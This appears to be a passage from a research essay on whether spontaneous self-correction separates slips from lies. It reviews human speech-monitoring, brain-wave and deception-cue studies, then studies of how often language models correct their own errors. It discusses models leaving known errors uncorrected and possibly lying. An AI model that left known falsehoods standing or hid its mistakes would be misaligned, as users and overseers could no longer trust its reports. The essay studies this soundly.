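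These replies keep the perceptual loop viable, but they also make it compatible with almost any result from aphasia. His objection to how Nozari's team counted detections is more damaging. They counted an error as detected if the patient said, for example, "dog... cat" or "dog... no". By then the patient had said "dog" aloud and may have caught the error by hearing it, which the conflict theory isn't meant to explain. A patient might also say "no" because the tester didn't look pleased, in which case the correction would not really be spontaneous.

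*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, a reply to Roelofs, accepts that correlations of this kind are unreliable, but argues that finding one supports a theory more than failing to find one refutes it. Conflict predicts detection only if speakers try hard to avoid rejecting correct words. If they shift their threshold, the expected relationship changes, so the conflict theory can also accommodate results that seem to contradict it. The aphasia data favour the theory for single-word naming, but not decisively.

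The perceptual loop has better support from an experiment on silent speech. Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt showed people pictures and asked them to press a button if the unspoken name contained a particular sound. Their response time depended on how far the sound was from the word's uniqueness point, where the word diverges from every other word in the language. The uniqueness point also affects how quickly people recognise words they hear, but it had no effect on how quickly participants named the pictures aloud, so they seem to have been listening to their inner speech. Nozari and colleagues accept that people can do this in silence but doubt that they do it while talking. Roelofs answers with an experiment in which people searched inner speech for sounds while counting aloud, which found the same pattern of results. But searching one word while reciting numbers is quite different from checking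 the word one is about to say.

The timing of repairs gives some support to both conflict and inner-listening theories of error detection. *SPACER* (Upadhye, Li and Futrell, 2025) cites Nooteboom and Quené, among others, for evidence that speakers check internal representations first and spoken words afterwards. In tongue-twister experiments, speakers who caught an error internally usually still said the start of the wrong word, because stopping took longer than starting to say it. They often made the correction without pausing after they broke off. A conflict theory can easily explain such quick corrections, because the intended word was already competing with the wrong one. But a speaker who caught the error by inner listening would also have had time to prepare the correction. The theories can be combined, with competition triggering detection both before and after speech begins.

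### What share of errors do speakers repair?

Levelt's speakers corrected 218 of their wrong colour names and left 254, a repair rate of 46%. They corrected about 15% of the errors that came well before the end of a phrase but 57% of those at the end, where Levelt thinks speakers pay more attention to what they have said. Portillo López (2025), in *Imperfect Language, Artificial Intelligence, and the Human Mind*, cites a 2000 review by Postma for the slightly higher estimate that speakers correct more than half of their errors.

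Both figures could be too low, because speakers may fix some errors before anyone hears them. A quarter of Levelt's repairs were covert, meaning the speaker hesitated or repeated something without changing it, as in "Then right, uh, grey." The speaker may have been about to say "blue" and stopped in time, or may just have needed a moment to find "grey". If all 69 covert repairs at colour names corrected errors, the repair rate for colours would rise from 46% to about 53%.

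The real increase is probably smaller. Levelt found that speakers hesitated more before less common colour names, but he found no reliable link between how common a name was and their spoken errors. This suggests that the hesitations came mostly from difficulty finding a word, not from catching a wrong one. The tongue-twister results also suggest that covert repairs are rare, since speakers seldom manage to stop before the error begins. But the "hit shed" experiment shows that people suppress some errors completely, and the count would miss any that left no hesitation.

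We also don't know how many of the 472 colour errors were slips. Levelt acknowledges that a speaker may have misperceived a dot. The most frequent correction was from "orange" to "pink", and some of those speakers may have thought the dot was orange until they looked again. Other errors look more like slips. In 28 of the 187 cases that Levelt could analyse, the wrong colour was the next one the speaker was due to mention, compared with about 19 expected by chance. One speaker said "right of purple" and then changed "purple" to "white", in a sentence that was going to end with "purple".

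People also leave some errors alone because correcting them would achieve little. Upadhye and colleagues took 576 utterances from recorded conversations in which the speaker had replaced a single word, and added 480 with no correction. They gave transcripts of the initial wording to 66 people and asked them to fix any wrong word. One speaker had said that retirees don't want the heat of Florida but don't want "the heat of the northeast" either, and then changed the second "heat" to "cold". Speakers were less likely to correct themselves when a reader's replacement fitted the context much better than the original word. The researchers infer that speakers intervene less when a listener could work out the meaning anyway. The evidence is indirect, because they used the readers' corrections to estimate where speakers could have corrected themselves. But the inference fits ordinary experience,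 and it means that a speaker can notice an error, judge it harmless and move on.

Given these rates, a missing correction is only limited evidence of a lie. If liars never took back a lie and people corrected half of their slips, a lie would be only twice as likely as a slip to go uncorrected. Most people slip far more often than they lie about the colour of a dot or the capital of Australia, so an uncorrected falsehood about either could still be more likely to be a slip.

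### What the brain registers after an error

Repairs reveal only the errors that speakers act on, but brain recordings can detect some of the others. Researchers place electrodes on a person's scalp and record small voltage changes while the person performs the same task many times. A single recording is too noisy to interpret, so they line up the recordings at the moment of each response and average the errors and the correct responses separately. The average for errors dips around the time of the error, in a wave called the error-related negativity. This wave appears in tasks with and without language, and much of the evidence suggests that it comes from the anterior cingulate cortex.

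In a standard task, people see a row of arrows, such as four pointing left with one in the middle pointing right, and press a button to give the direction of the middle one. The outer arrows sometimes lead them to press the left button by mistake. In the conflict-monitoring model of Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, which Nozari's theory builds on, the brain keeps processing the middle arrow after the press. The correct response therefore becomes active while the wrong one is still active, and the wave reflects the conflict between them. After a correct press, further processing supports the response already made, so there is less conflict.

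Holroyd and Coles explain the wave differently. They propose that another part of the brain detects the error and signals the anterior cingulate cortex, which uses the signal to adjust behaviour. Roelofs adopts this view because it would allow a comprehension-based monitor to produce the wave. He also cites a study of bilingual speakers naming pictures, in which the wave became smaller as conflict increased, the reverse of what the conflict model predicts. The wave is a well-established sign of error, but its cause is still disputed.

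*Role of the lateral prefrontal cortex in speech monitoring* reports that the wave peaks within 100 milliseconds of the start of a spoken word, before speakers can use the sound of their own voice, and that in healthy people it is larger for errors than for correct words. In tasks without language, patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, show waves of the same size after errors and correct responses. Such patients were recorded to test whether the same happens in speech. One patient, whose damage extended into the left temporal lobe, did lack the usual difference when speaking. The study suggests that monitoring inner speech depends on the medial frontal cortex working with language areas in the temporal lobe, though a single patient is thin evidence for that.

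A second wave, the error positivity, follows within a few hundred milliseconds and is more closely tied to awareness of the error. Eye-movement experiments show how the two waves differ. Participants have to look away from a light that suddenly appears, but their eyes often jump towards it first. Their eyes usually correct course at once, but participants are unaware of many of these errors. After each trial, they report whether they made a mistake. The early wave follows both reported and unreported errors, while the later one is much larger for reported errors.

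Researchers still disagree about how much the early wave depends on awareness. Roelofs quotes a review by Wessel that found many studies where the wave was larger for errors people noticed, and few if any strong enough to show no relationship. The eye-movement results still matter for the repair test because people corrected themselves without knowing they had gone wrong, so an unprompted correction need not involve recognizing an error. The brain also seems able to register an error separately from working out the right response, and the same could be true of language models. Neither wave by itself shows that a speaker was honest, and researchers have also looked for such signals while people lie.

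### Honest speakers who do not repair

People with jargon aphasia speak fluently but use many wrong or invented words, often without seeming to notice. When asked to name a table, someone with the condition may say a word that doesn't exist and carry on without correcting it. These errors are slips, at least when the person meant to say something else, and nothing about them suggests that the speaker is trying to mislead. A test that counted only corrections would group these speakers with liars.

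Poor comprehension can't fully explain failures of monitoring, although people who can't understand speech may not hear that their own makes no sense. Roelofs describes a patient, studied by Marshall and colleagues, who understood speech well but was poor at monitoring their own. Therapy made the patient better at noticing errors but no better at naming things. The researchers thought it had strengthened the patient's representations of word meanings, giving the monitor a more reliable basis for comparison. The patient's earlier failure to react to errors was therefore weak evidence of what they would have done after noticing one. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* also reports that the ability to detect errors predicts how well people with aphasia respond to therapy.

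After some kinds of brain damage, people confabulate, which means they describe events that never happened, or that happened years ago, without intending to deceive anyone. A man who has been in hospital for a month might tell a visitor that he spent the morning at the office. His words come out exactly as he meant them, so a monitor that compares speech with the intended message will not detect an error. If he then asks for his coat because he is late for a meeting, he evidently believes what he said.

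Yet the same man might answer correctly if a nurse asked him the next day whether he still had a job. An observer who judged his story by that stored knowledge, rather than by what he believed while telling it, would think he was lying.

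## Do people correct themselves less when they lie?

People who lie seem to correct themselves slightly less often than people who tell the truth, but the difference is far too small to pick out a liar. The repair test checks whether a speaker would take back one particular false statement. Researchers who study lying have mostly counted the corrections in a whole account, which is easier but leaves much of that question open.

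### A small difference from a small sample

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) is a meta-analysis that pools 1,338 estimates from earlier studies of how 158 features of behaviour differ between lies and truths. Five of the estimates, from a total of 183 people, concerned spontaneous corrections, where a speaker revises part of an account without a prompt. Lies contained fewer of these corrections than truths did.

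On average, lies contained fewer corrections than truthful accounts (d = −0.29, 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.02). Here, d is the average for lies minus the average for truthful accounts, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accounts vary. For example, if truthful accounts averaged three corrections with a standard deviation of two, lies would average about 2.4.

If corrections are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, and truthful accounts average 0.29 standard deviations more of them, a randomly chosen truthful account contains more corrections than a randomly chosen lie about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This probability is Φ(0.29/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The √2 is there because the difference between two accounts has a standard deviation √2 times as large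 as either group's. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 51% and 65%. These estimates are approximate because corrections come in small whole numbers and many pairs of accounts would tie.

A listener usually has only one account to judge. If half of all accounts were lies, and the listener believed everyone who made more than a certain number of corrections, the listener would be right only about 56% of the time, even with the best cut-off.

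The estimate may also be too high. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero, and if none of the 158 features were related to lying, about eight would still pass that test by chance. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated the reported strength of many cues to deception. When small studies are published mainly if they find an effect, the published ones overstate it. This result is an obvious candidate for such inflation because it is based on only five estimates from 183 people.

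The same meta-analysis found no difference (d = 0.00) in a larger set of 17 estimates, which covered speech disturbances other than "ah". This class includes slips of the tongue and sentences that the speaker changes partway through. Levelt's speaker who replaced "left" with "pink" would probably fall into it, so the class is arguably closer to the repair test than the corrections category is. But it counts errors and repairs together, so if lying made people slip more often and repair fewer of their slips, the two changes could cancel out. The result suggests that lies contain about as many of these disturbances as truthful accounts, but it doesn't show whether liars repair the same share of their slips.

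### Corrections as a sign of truth

Courts in several countries admit evidence from psychologists who count corrections in a witness's favour. Their method, Criteria-Based Content Analysis, began as a way to assess children's allegations of sexual abuse. An evaluator searches a transcript for 19 features, such as quantity of detail, reported conversation and unexpected complications. Sporer, Hauch and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* that an account meeting these criteria is more likely to describe something the narrator lived through. The reasoning comes from the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, who proposed that memories of real events differ in content and quality from invented ones.

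Spontaneous corrections are the fourteenth criterion. They belong to a group that concerns the speaker's motives more than their memory, along with admitting to forgetting something and doubting one's own testimony. The idea is that liars want to seem certain and worry that a correction will make their story look unreliable, while honest witnesses care less about the impression they make and correct their mistakes.

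A woman describing a burglary might say that the man came in through the kitchen door, then remember that she had locked it and say he must have used the window. An evaluator would count this correction in her favour. But she believed the first version when she gave it, so she corrected a false belief, not a slip. The criterion covers both kinds of correction, which suits a court that wants to know whether she was there but makes it less useful for separating slips from other errors.

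Amado, Arce and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults*, combined 39 studies of adults. In the 29 studies that covered corrections, with 1,842 statements, they found a d of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.26). A positive d here means that true accounts contained more corrections, the reverse of the sign convention DePaulo's team used. The difference is in the same direction as the one DePaulo's team found but about half as large. A random true account would contain more corrections than a random false one about 55% of the time. Four of the 19 criteria had a lower d than corrections, and quantity of detail had the highest, at 0.55.

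Inconsistent scoring may partly explain why the effect is weak. Reliability averaged only 0.61 across the criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and adjusting for this raises the figure for corrections to 0.20. The variation between studies is a bigger problem. Amado and colleagues give an 80% credibility interval of −0.56 to 0.97, the range that should contain the true effect in 80% of comparable settings. If the effects are normally distributed, then in over a third of settings people giving false accounts would correct themselves more than people telling the truth.

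Some of the people counted as liars may have believed their stories. The search covered studies of implanted memories as well as deliberate inventions, and the figure for corrections does not separate the two. Someone who sincerely remembers an event that never happened has no reason to hide mistakes in the telling, so including such accounts could make any difference between liars and honest witnesses look smaller than it is.

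Corrections might separate truth from lies better in criminal cases, where more is at stake than in a laboratory. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception in general were stronger when people were motivated to succeed and when they lied about a transgression. Across the six field studies that Amado and colleagues analysed, with 422 statements, corrections did not reliably separate true from false statements, but they did in five studies of sexual offences and partner violence, with 263 statements. The change seems to come from leaving out a single study of a different kind of crime, so neither result is secure.

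Field studies also have trouble establishing which statements are true. Researchers often have to rely on court judgments, and a court may have believed a witness partly because she corrected herself. Corrections would then appear to indicate truth even if they didn't.

Some false accounts still look true when evaluators use all the criteria together. Amado and colleagues cite a study of partner violence that found up to 13 criteria in a fabricated statement. To reject every fabrication in that study, an evaluator would have to require at least 14 criteria, and only 36% of the true statements met that standard.

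### Fewer errors or fewer repairs?

If liars do make fewer corrections, it may be because they make fewer errors, and they may be just as ready to correct the errors they make. DePaulo's team found that liars were less forthcoming in some ways and that their stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections. A man with an invented alibi has good reason to keep it short and rehearse it. Suppose he makes four errors and corrects two, while an honest witness makes ten and corrects five. The liar has made fewer corrections, but both have corrected half of their errors.

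To compare how readily liars and honest speakers correct themselves, researchers would have to know how many errors each speaker left uncorrected, as Levelt did with his dot patterns. Those errors are harder to count when a man invents an afternoon at the cinema. Researchers could give liars a false story to learn, then check what they said against both the script and the truth. They would also need to check honest speakers' accounts against events the researchers had recorded.

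A total also doesn't show which statements a liar corrected. The man might say he went to the cinema on Tuesday, then change it to Wednesday because the alibi is for Wednesday. Like the woman who changed "cellar" to "Leeds", he has corrected a slip to tell the lie he planned, and he hasn't changed his main claim that he was at the cinema. Similarly, if a language model often fixes dates and spellings in a false story, that doesn't show it would correct the falsehood.

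### Can liars learn to add corrections?

A liar who knows that evaluators look for corrections can easily add them. Saying "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" takes almost no effort and commits the speaker to very little, whereas convincing detail takes imagination to invent and has to be remembered later. The false start may not be a slip, since the liar may have planned both days in advance.

There is little evidence on how well coaching helps liars pass as truthful. Amado and colleagues found three studies that compared truthful accounts with those of coached liars, and these tested the criteria as a whole, not corrections in particular. The differences were −0.44, 0.11 and 0.37, so they weren't all in the same direction. The studies were also too small to show whether coaching defeats the method. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, but these studies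 had chances of 41%, 6% and 26%. Still, corrections are so easy to fake that they should count for little when the speaker knows someone is looking for them.

### Conflict signals during deception

Brain recordings may show whether a liar registers a conflict that never leads to a correction. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2010) explain in *The presentation order of cue and target matters in deception study* that researchers first saw a brain wave called the error-related negativity after mistakes, and later found similar waves after correct responses. They use a broader name, medial frontal negativity, for the waves that follow correct responses, and they count a lie told on instruction as correct.

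Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses*, tried to make the lying realistic. Two teachers took students at a Chinese police university to a laboratory, told them about its history, and asked them to keep the visit secret and pretend not to know the teachers if anyone asked. Two days later, the students took what they thought was a survey about research at the school, supervised by an official who might punish them for lying. They saw photographs of the teachers, celebrities and strangers, and pressed one key for people they knew and another for people they didn't. The researchers recruited 33 students and analysed 27, leaving out four who hadn't lied and two whose recordings were too noisy.

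Wu and colleagues compared two denials made with the same key, a false one about a teacher and a truthful one about a stranger. The medial frontal negativity was larger for the lies between 110 and 150 milliseconds after the key press. They think that the truthful answer remains active after the person has given the false one, and that the wave reflects the conflict between the two answers. This is plausible, but only the teachers' faces were familiar, and the analysis included no truthful answers about them, so recognition could account for some of the difference.

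The experiment by Dong and colleagues avoids that problem, because all the faces were unfamiliar. Participants judged whether each face was attractive, and a letter on the screen told them to answer truthfully or to give the opposite answer. The researchers recruited 19 people and analysed data from 16. The wave was again larger for the false answers, this time 40 to 90 milliseconds after the response. But the participants weren't deceiving anyone, because they were following instructions from people who knew which answers would be false, and a game in which "yes" means "no" might produce the same conflict.

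Conflict signals can also appear when people answer honestly. Hein and Leue (2021), in *Concealing Untrustworthiness*, studied a different wave, the N2, which appears about 200 to 350 milliseconds after someone sees a picture and, in their task, came before the response. Participants learned to label certain faces as trustworthy and others as untrustworthy, and then had to call some of the untrustworthy ones trustworthy. Of 73 participants, 36 had no usable record of their responses and seven had too little clean data, which left 30. The wave was larger when people were about to misdescribe an untrustworthy face than when they were about to describe a trustworthy one truthfully. It was also larger when they were about to describe an untrustworthy face truthfully. This held for two of the three ways the researchers measured the wave. A large N2 therefore doesn't show that a lie is coming.

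Slips and lies can produce similar signals because both may involve competition between two answers. When a travel agent means to say "Canberra" but says "Sydney", the two names compete and she says the one she didn't intend. When she lies about the capital, the same names may compete, but she means to say "Sydney". A signal that measures only the competition could be equally strong in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would also have to know which answer she intended. Wu's team got their result by averaging about 96 lies and 110 truthful answers per person, so the recordings wouldn't be enough to judge a single statement.

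A later wave might help separate slips from lies. The error positivity, which follows an ordinary mistake, is larger when people know they have made one. Wu and colleagues found a wave that they compare to it, 240 to 280 milliseconds after the key press, and it was smaller after lies than after truthful answers. If the two waves have the same source, slips that the speaker notices and lies should both produce a large early wave, but the later wave should be large after the slips and small after the lies, because a liar who says what she planned has made no mistake to notice. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other deception studies have not found this later effect, and they suggest emotion or low confidence as possible causes.

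Checking this would require recording slips and lies from the same people in the same task. Wu's experiment may have produced some suitable slips, since a student trying to keep the secret could easily press the "known" key by accident when a teacher's face appeared. The researchers left any such trials out of the analysis.

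## How often do language models correct an error without being asked?

Most language models seem to correct far fewer of their own errors than the people who described Levelt's dot patterns, who corrected 46% of their wrong colour names. In the most direct measurement so far, four models carried on with a maths solution after their first mistake. Depending on the model, only 0.5% to 7.7% of the continuations contained a phrase such as "wait" or "mistake". Models trained to reason at length recheck their work much more often, but frequently when nothing is wrong.

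Published figures for "self-correction" vary widely, partly because researchers use the word for quite different experiments. With the itinerary that calls Sydney the capital, a researcher could:

- let the model finish, then ask it to check what it wrote (a prompted second look);
- insert "Sydney, the capital" into the model's reply and let it carry on (a planted error);
- wait for the model to write something false by itself, and see whether it takes it back (an error in running text).

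A language model can correct an error fully spontaneously only if it made the error while writing continuous text, because then the mistake is its own and nobody has hinted at it.

### Asking for a second look

Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that when models were prompted to review their own reasoning without outside feedback, their accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell. This dampened early hopes for prompted self-correction. The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same difficulty.

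Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight models, the largest about 40 times the size of the smallest. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time. If its result didn't match the known answer, the model had to name the first faulty step and start again from just before it. This produced a gain of 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step answers. Without the known answer, a model has to judge for itself whether it went wrong, and the team found that existing methods can then spoil more answers than they fix. Their method still did better, but much of the difficulty evidently lies in recognising that an answer is wrong.

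A model can also correct an error it hasn't recognised. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) examined 346 errors that three models made on maths word problems. Claude identified only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them, probably because a second attempt is sometimes right by luck. Samanta's team suspects that such luck accounts for many reported gains. In Li's study, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, a low correction rate may partly reflect how good a model is.

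A request to reconsider can also make models waver on simple factual questions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*. A model that abandons the correct answer "Canberra" after such a request had no error to correct, so the repair test cannot use changes of this kind.

### The same mistake in the user's words and the model's

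*Self-Correction Bench*, by Ken Tsui, compares how a model responds to a mistake in its own turn and to the same mistake in the user's turn. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user asks the question and adds that the answer is 3. Only the markers that show whose turn it is differ. In Tsui's printed example, the model ends its turn without comment when the mistake is in its own reply, but explains at length that the answer is wrong when the user gives it.

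There are 286 trivial questions of this sort. Another 1,313 items are school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 altered the reasoning, and 448 contain genuine mistakes from solutions that language models had written. For each model, Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the mistake in the model's turn ÷ accuracy after the mistake in the user's turn)

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own. This relative drop, called the blind spot, is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%, so they recovered from a mistake in their own turn roughly a third as often as from the same mistake in the user's. Ignorance can't explain the gap, because a model that corrects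 a user's claim that 1 + 1 = 3 knows the right answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In common training sets of example conversations, the typical example contains no words such as "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, so it seems to have learned a general habit of going back over its own text rather than new knowledge.

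The experiment also suggests that the model's internal representation of conversational role holds correction back. For two small models, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the mistake, once with the mistake in the model's turn and once in the user's. Tsui calls the average difference between them the conversational-role direction. Subtracting this vector while the model processes its own mistake moves its internal state towards the one it has when the mistake is the user's. In most of the tests, the models reached the right answer more often as Tsui subtracted more of the vector, up to three times its length, while a random vector of the same length generally had little effect. A vector computed from the school maths problems also worked on other questions. Under the strongest steering, the Llama model occasionally wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting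 the mistake, as if it were replying to somebody else.

The steering shows that these models could correct the mistake, and that the way they represented whose turn it was in helped prevent them from doing so. It does not establish that the vector represents authorship, because moving the mistake from one turn to the other changes both its apparent source and its position in the conversation, and the design cannot separate the two.

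Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the models and more than doubled their accuracy. The word must work mostly by some means other than making the model treat its own text as someone else's, because it shifted the activations along the role direction by less than a tenth of the vector's length in both models. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that re-evaluation tends to follow such words. If so, "Wait" may add to a model's readiness to correct errors as well as reveal it.

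The 64.5% figure describes planted mistakes, and Tsui says it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left standing in their answers, then presented each one as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that share in their own answers but had not done so. This is a lower bound because the models may or may not have known enough to catch the rest. The range does not measure how often models correct their own errors unprompted, because the sample leaves out every error they corrected that way.

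### Fixing an answer without mentioning the mistake

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found an even sharper contrast by changing where a false claim appeared. They planted a claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim in a user message, a calculator's output or a block of stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model named the false claim and rejected it. In most of the 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 problems, the most effective outside source raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in about 87% of cases when it also appeared as a stored memory.

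Every version included the request to audit, so these corrections were not spontaneous. The outside versions also set the claim apart from the surrounding text, and in a further test on one model, part of the improvement came from that separation and part from the label. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, which is more useful for the repair test. This is like writing "Canberra" on day nine of the itinerary and leaving "Sydney, the capital" on day one.

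*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports another planted-error experiment. It takes problems that a model has solved correctly, alters one step of the solution, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. According to an automated judge, the model corrected the altered step in 27% of continuations, reached the right answer without correcting the step in 45%, and carried the mistake through to a wrong answer in 28%. A set of fixed rules applied to the same experiment put corrections at 18%, so two reasonable scoring methods give quite different rates. Counting every right final answer as a self-correction would put the rate at over 70%.

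### When the mistake is the model's own

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied mistakes that models made themselves. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After every step, they had to give two percentages for their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the mistakes were mostly on problems it could solve. Claude Opus 5.5, which did not see the percentages, looked for the first wrong step in each solution. It found errors in 2,017 solutions and agreed with Theron's own reading in 28 of 30 cases.

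The models showed almost no sign of detecting their errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was on track ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. Theron also calculated how well these confidence percentages distinguished wrong steps from right ones at the same position in a solution, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561.

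To find out whether doubt would have helped, Theron cut a sample of solutions off just after the first wrong step, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. For comparison, Theron left the model's own percentages in place in other continuations, and in one condition added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The table gives the results when the model received no further instruction to re-examine the work.

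| Model | Backtracking phrases, own percentages | Right answer, own percentages | Right answer, 95% inserted | Right answer, 10% inserted | Right answer, error pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

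The backtracking column is the closest measure here of spontaneous repair. It counts continuations with words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate", and a check of 100 matches found that 94% reflected genuine reconsideration. It may overestimate unprompted repair, because asking for a confidence rating after every step encourages the model to check its work. It also misses silent repairs, which must have been common for Qwen, since 21.4% of its continuations reached the right answer but only 1.4% contained a backtracking phrase. Silent repairs leave the wrong step in place, so they are not retractions, and some may have come more from luckily taking a different route than from checking.

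Replacing a confidence figure of 95% with 10% raised the share of right answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Theron concludes that the models fail to correct errors mainly because they don't detect them. Their confidence stayed high at the error, whereas it should have dropped if they had noticed the error but been unable to act on it. Inserting a low figure should also have made little difference in that case, but it led them to correct more errors, even though it didn't explain what was wrong. Phi-4 fits this account especially well, since it almost never recovered by itself but reached the right answer in 43% of continuations when told that the step contained an error.

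Detecting errors is only part of the problem, because models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is. Mistral reached the right answer in only 13.3% of cases when the added sentence named the faulty step, and no model did so in as many as half. Inserted doubt can also lower success when the preceding step is correct. When Theron gave models a low figure after a correct step, Llama's success rate fell from 81.8% to 68.8%, and with an instruction to re-examine doubtful work it fell from 76.2% to 53.4%. A model that corrects an error after an outsider raises a doubt may therefore have recognised the error, or it may just be willing to abandon whatever it wrote last.

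An error also counts as detected here only if the model's written percentage reflects it. A model might register an error internally and still write 99%, because it usually writes confident numbers. Theron lists this as a possible explanation, along with a tendency to commit to text already written and an inability to judge the step. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. Detection also doesn't guarantee correction, since a model can notice an error and keep repeating it.

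At these rates, an uncorrected error is very weak evidence of a lie in the repair test. If models corrected 7.7% of their slips and never took back a lie, a lie would be only about 1.08 times as likely as a slip to go uncorrected. If they corrected about half their slips, as humans do, it would be twice as likely. A correction could still be informative, but corrections would be rare. Maths mistakes are also an imperfect substitute for slips, because a model that rates a wrong step at 99% may believe it, as far as anyone can tell from its output.

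### What reasoning models learn

Developers often teach models to reason at length with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right. A solution that makes an error and then corrects it earns the same reward as one that was right throughout, so the model learns to produce both without anyone having to mark the good corrections. Developers can also teach another model to correct itself by training it on a reasoning model's text.

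In *Self-Correction Bench*, training two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning examples reduced their blind spots for planted errors by 84%. After a mistake planted in a school maths problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" 72.5% of the time. Qwen3-14B, which lets users switch reasoning on or off, reached the right answer after 84% of planted mistakes with reasoning on, but only 12% with it off. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, the figure was 87%. Whether a model corrects an error can therefore depend on a setting, and a researcher applying the repair test would have to report which setting was used.

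Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, looked for corrections in complete solutions to maths problems, without planting any errors. They used GPT-5 to find solutions that took a wrong path, turned back and ended with the right answer. Six standard models each produced 10 to 44 of these out of 4,800 solutions, or under 1%. Four reasoning models each produced 622 to 755, or about 13 to 16% if they also wrote 4,800 solutions apiece. These percentages can't be compared directly with the human repair rate, because they are shares of all solutions, not of errors, and they leave out attempted corrections that ended in a wrong answer.

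Standard models corrected themselves mostly after a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check. Reasoning models did this too, but 22 to 35% of their corrections began with only an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", when there was no obvious problem. Many wrong solutions stay coherent while moving away from the correct answer, so no contradiction appears that would prompt a standard model to correct itself. This agrees with Theron's finding that its models failed mainly because nothing alerted them to the error.

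Kim and colleagues taught a model to voice doubts, or to stop voicing them, with as few as 800 examples. They regard voicing doubts as a linguistic habit rather than an extraordinary ability. A developer could therefore make a model much more likely to correct itself without changing whether it is honest, so a difference in correction rates between two models is weak evidence of which one lies more.

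### Does backtracking follow real errors?

When the reasoning models in that study went back because of doubt alone, the solution had gone wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 37.3% for one of the smaller models to 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. Kim and colleagues defend the habit on the grounds that doubt that is often mistaken is more useful than no doubt at all. That is fair if the aim is to solve more problems, but identifying slips requires a signal that occurs mainly when there is an error.

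Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model reached a possible final answer. They called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more to correct.

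The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that a model fixes. Kang and colleagues report that reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time and reflection adds three points, the net gain equals a tenth of its wrong first answers. That is still low, and it excludes corrections made before the first answer.

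Training on reflections may not teach models to correct their errors. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions with many reflections instead of few, accuracy rose by about four points, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections helped by exposing the models to more ways of solving a problem.

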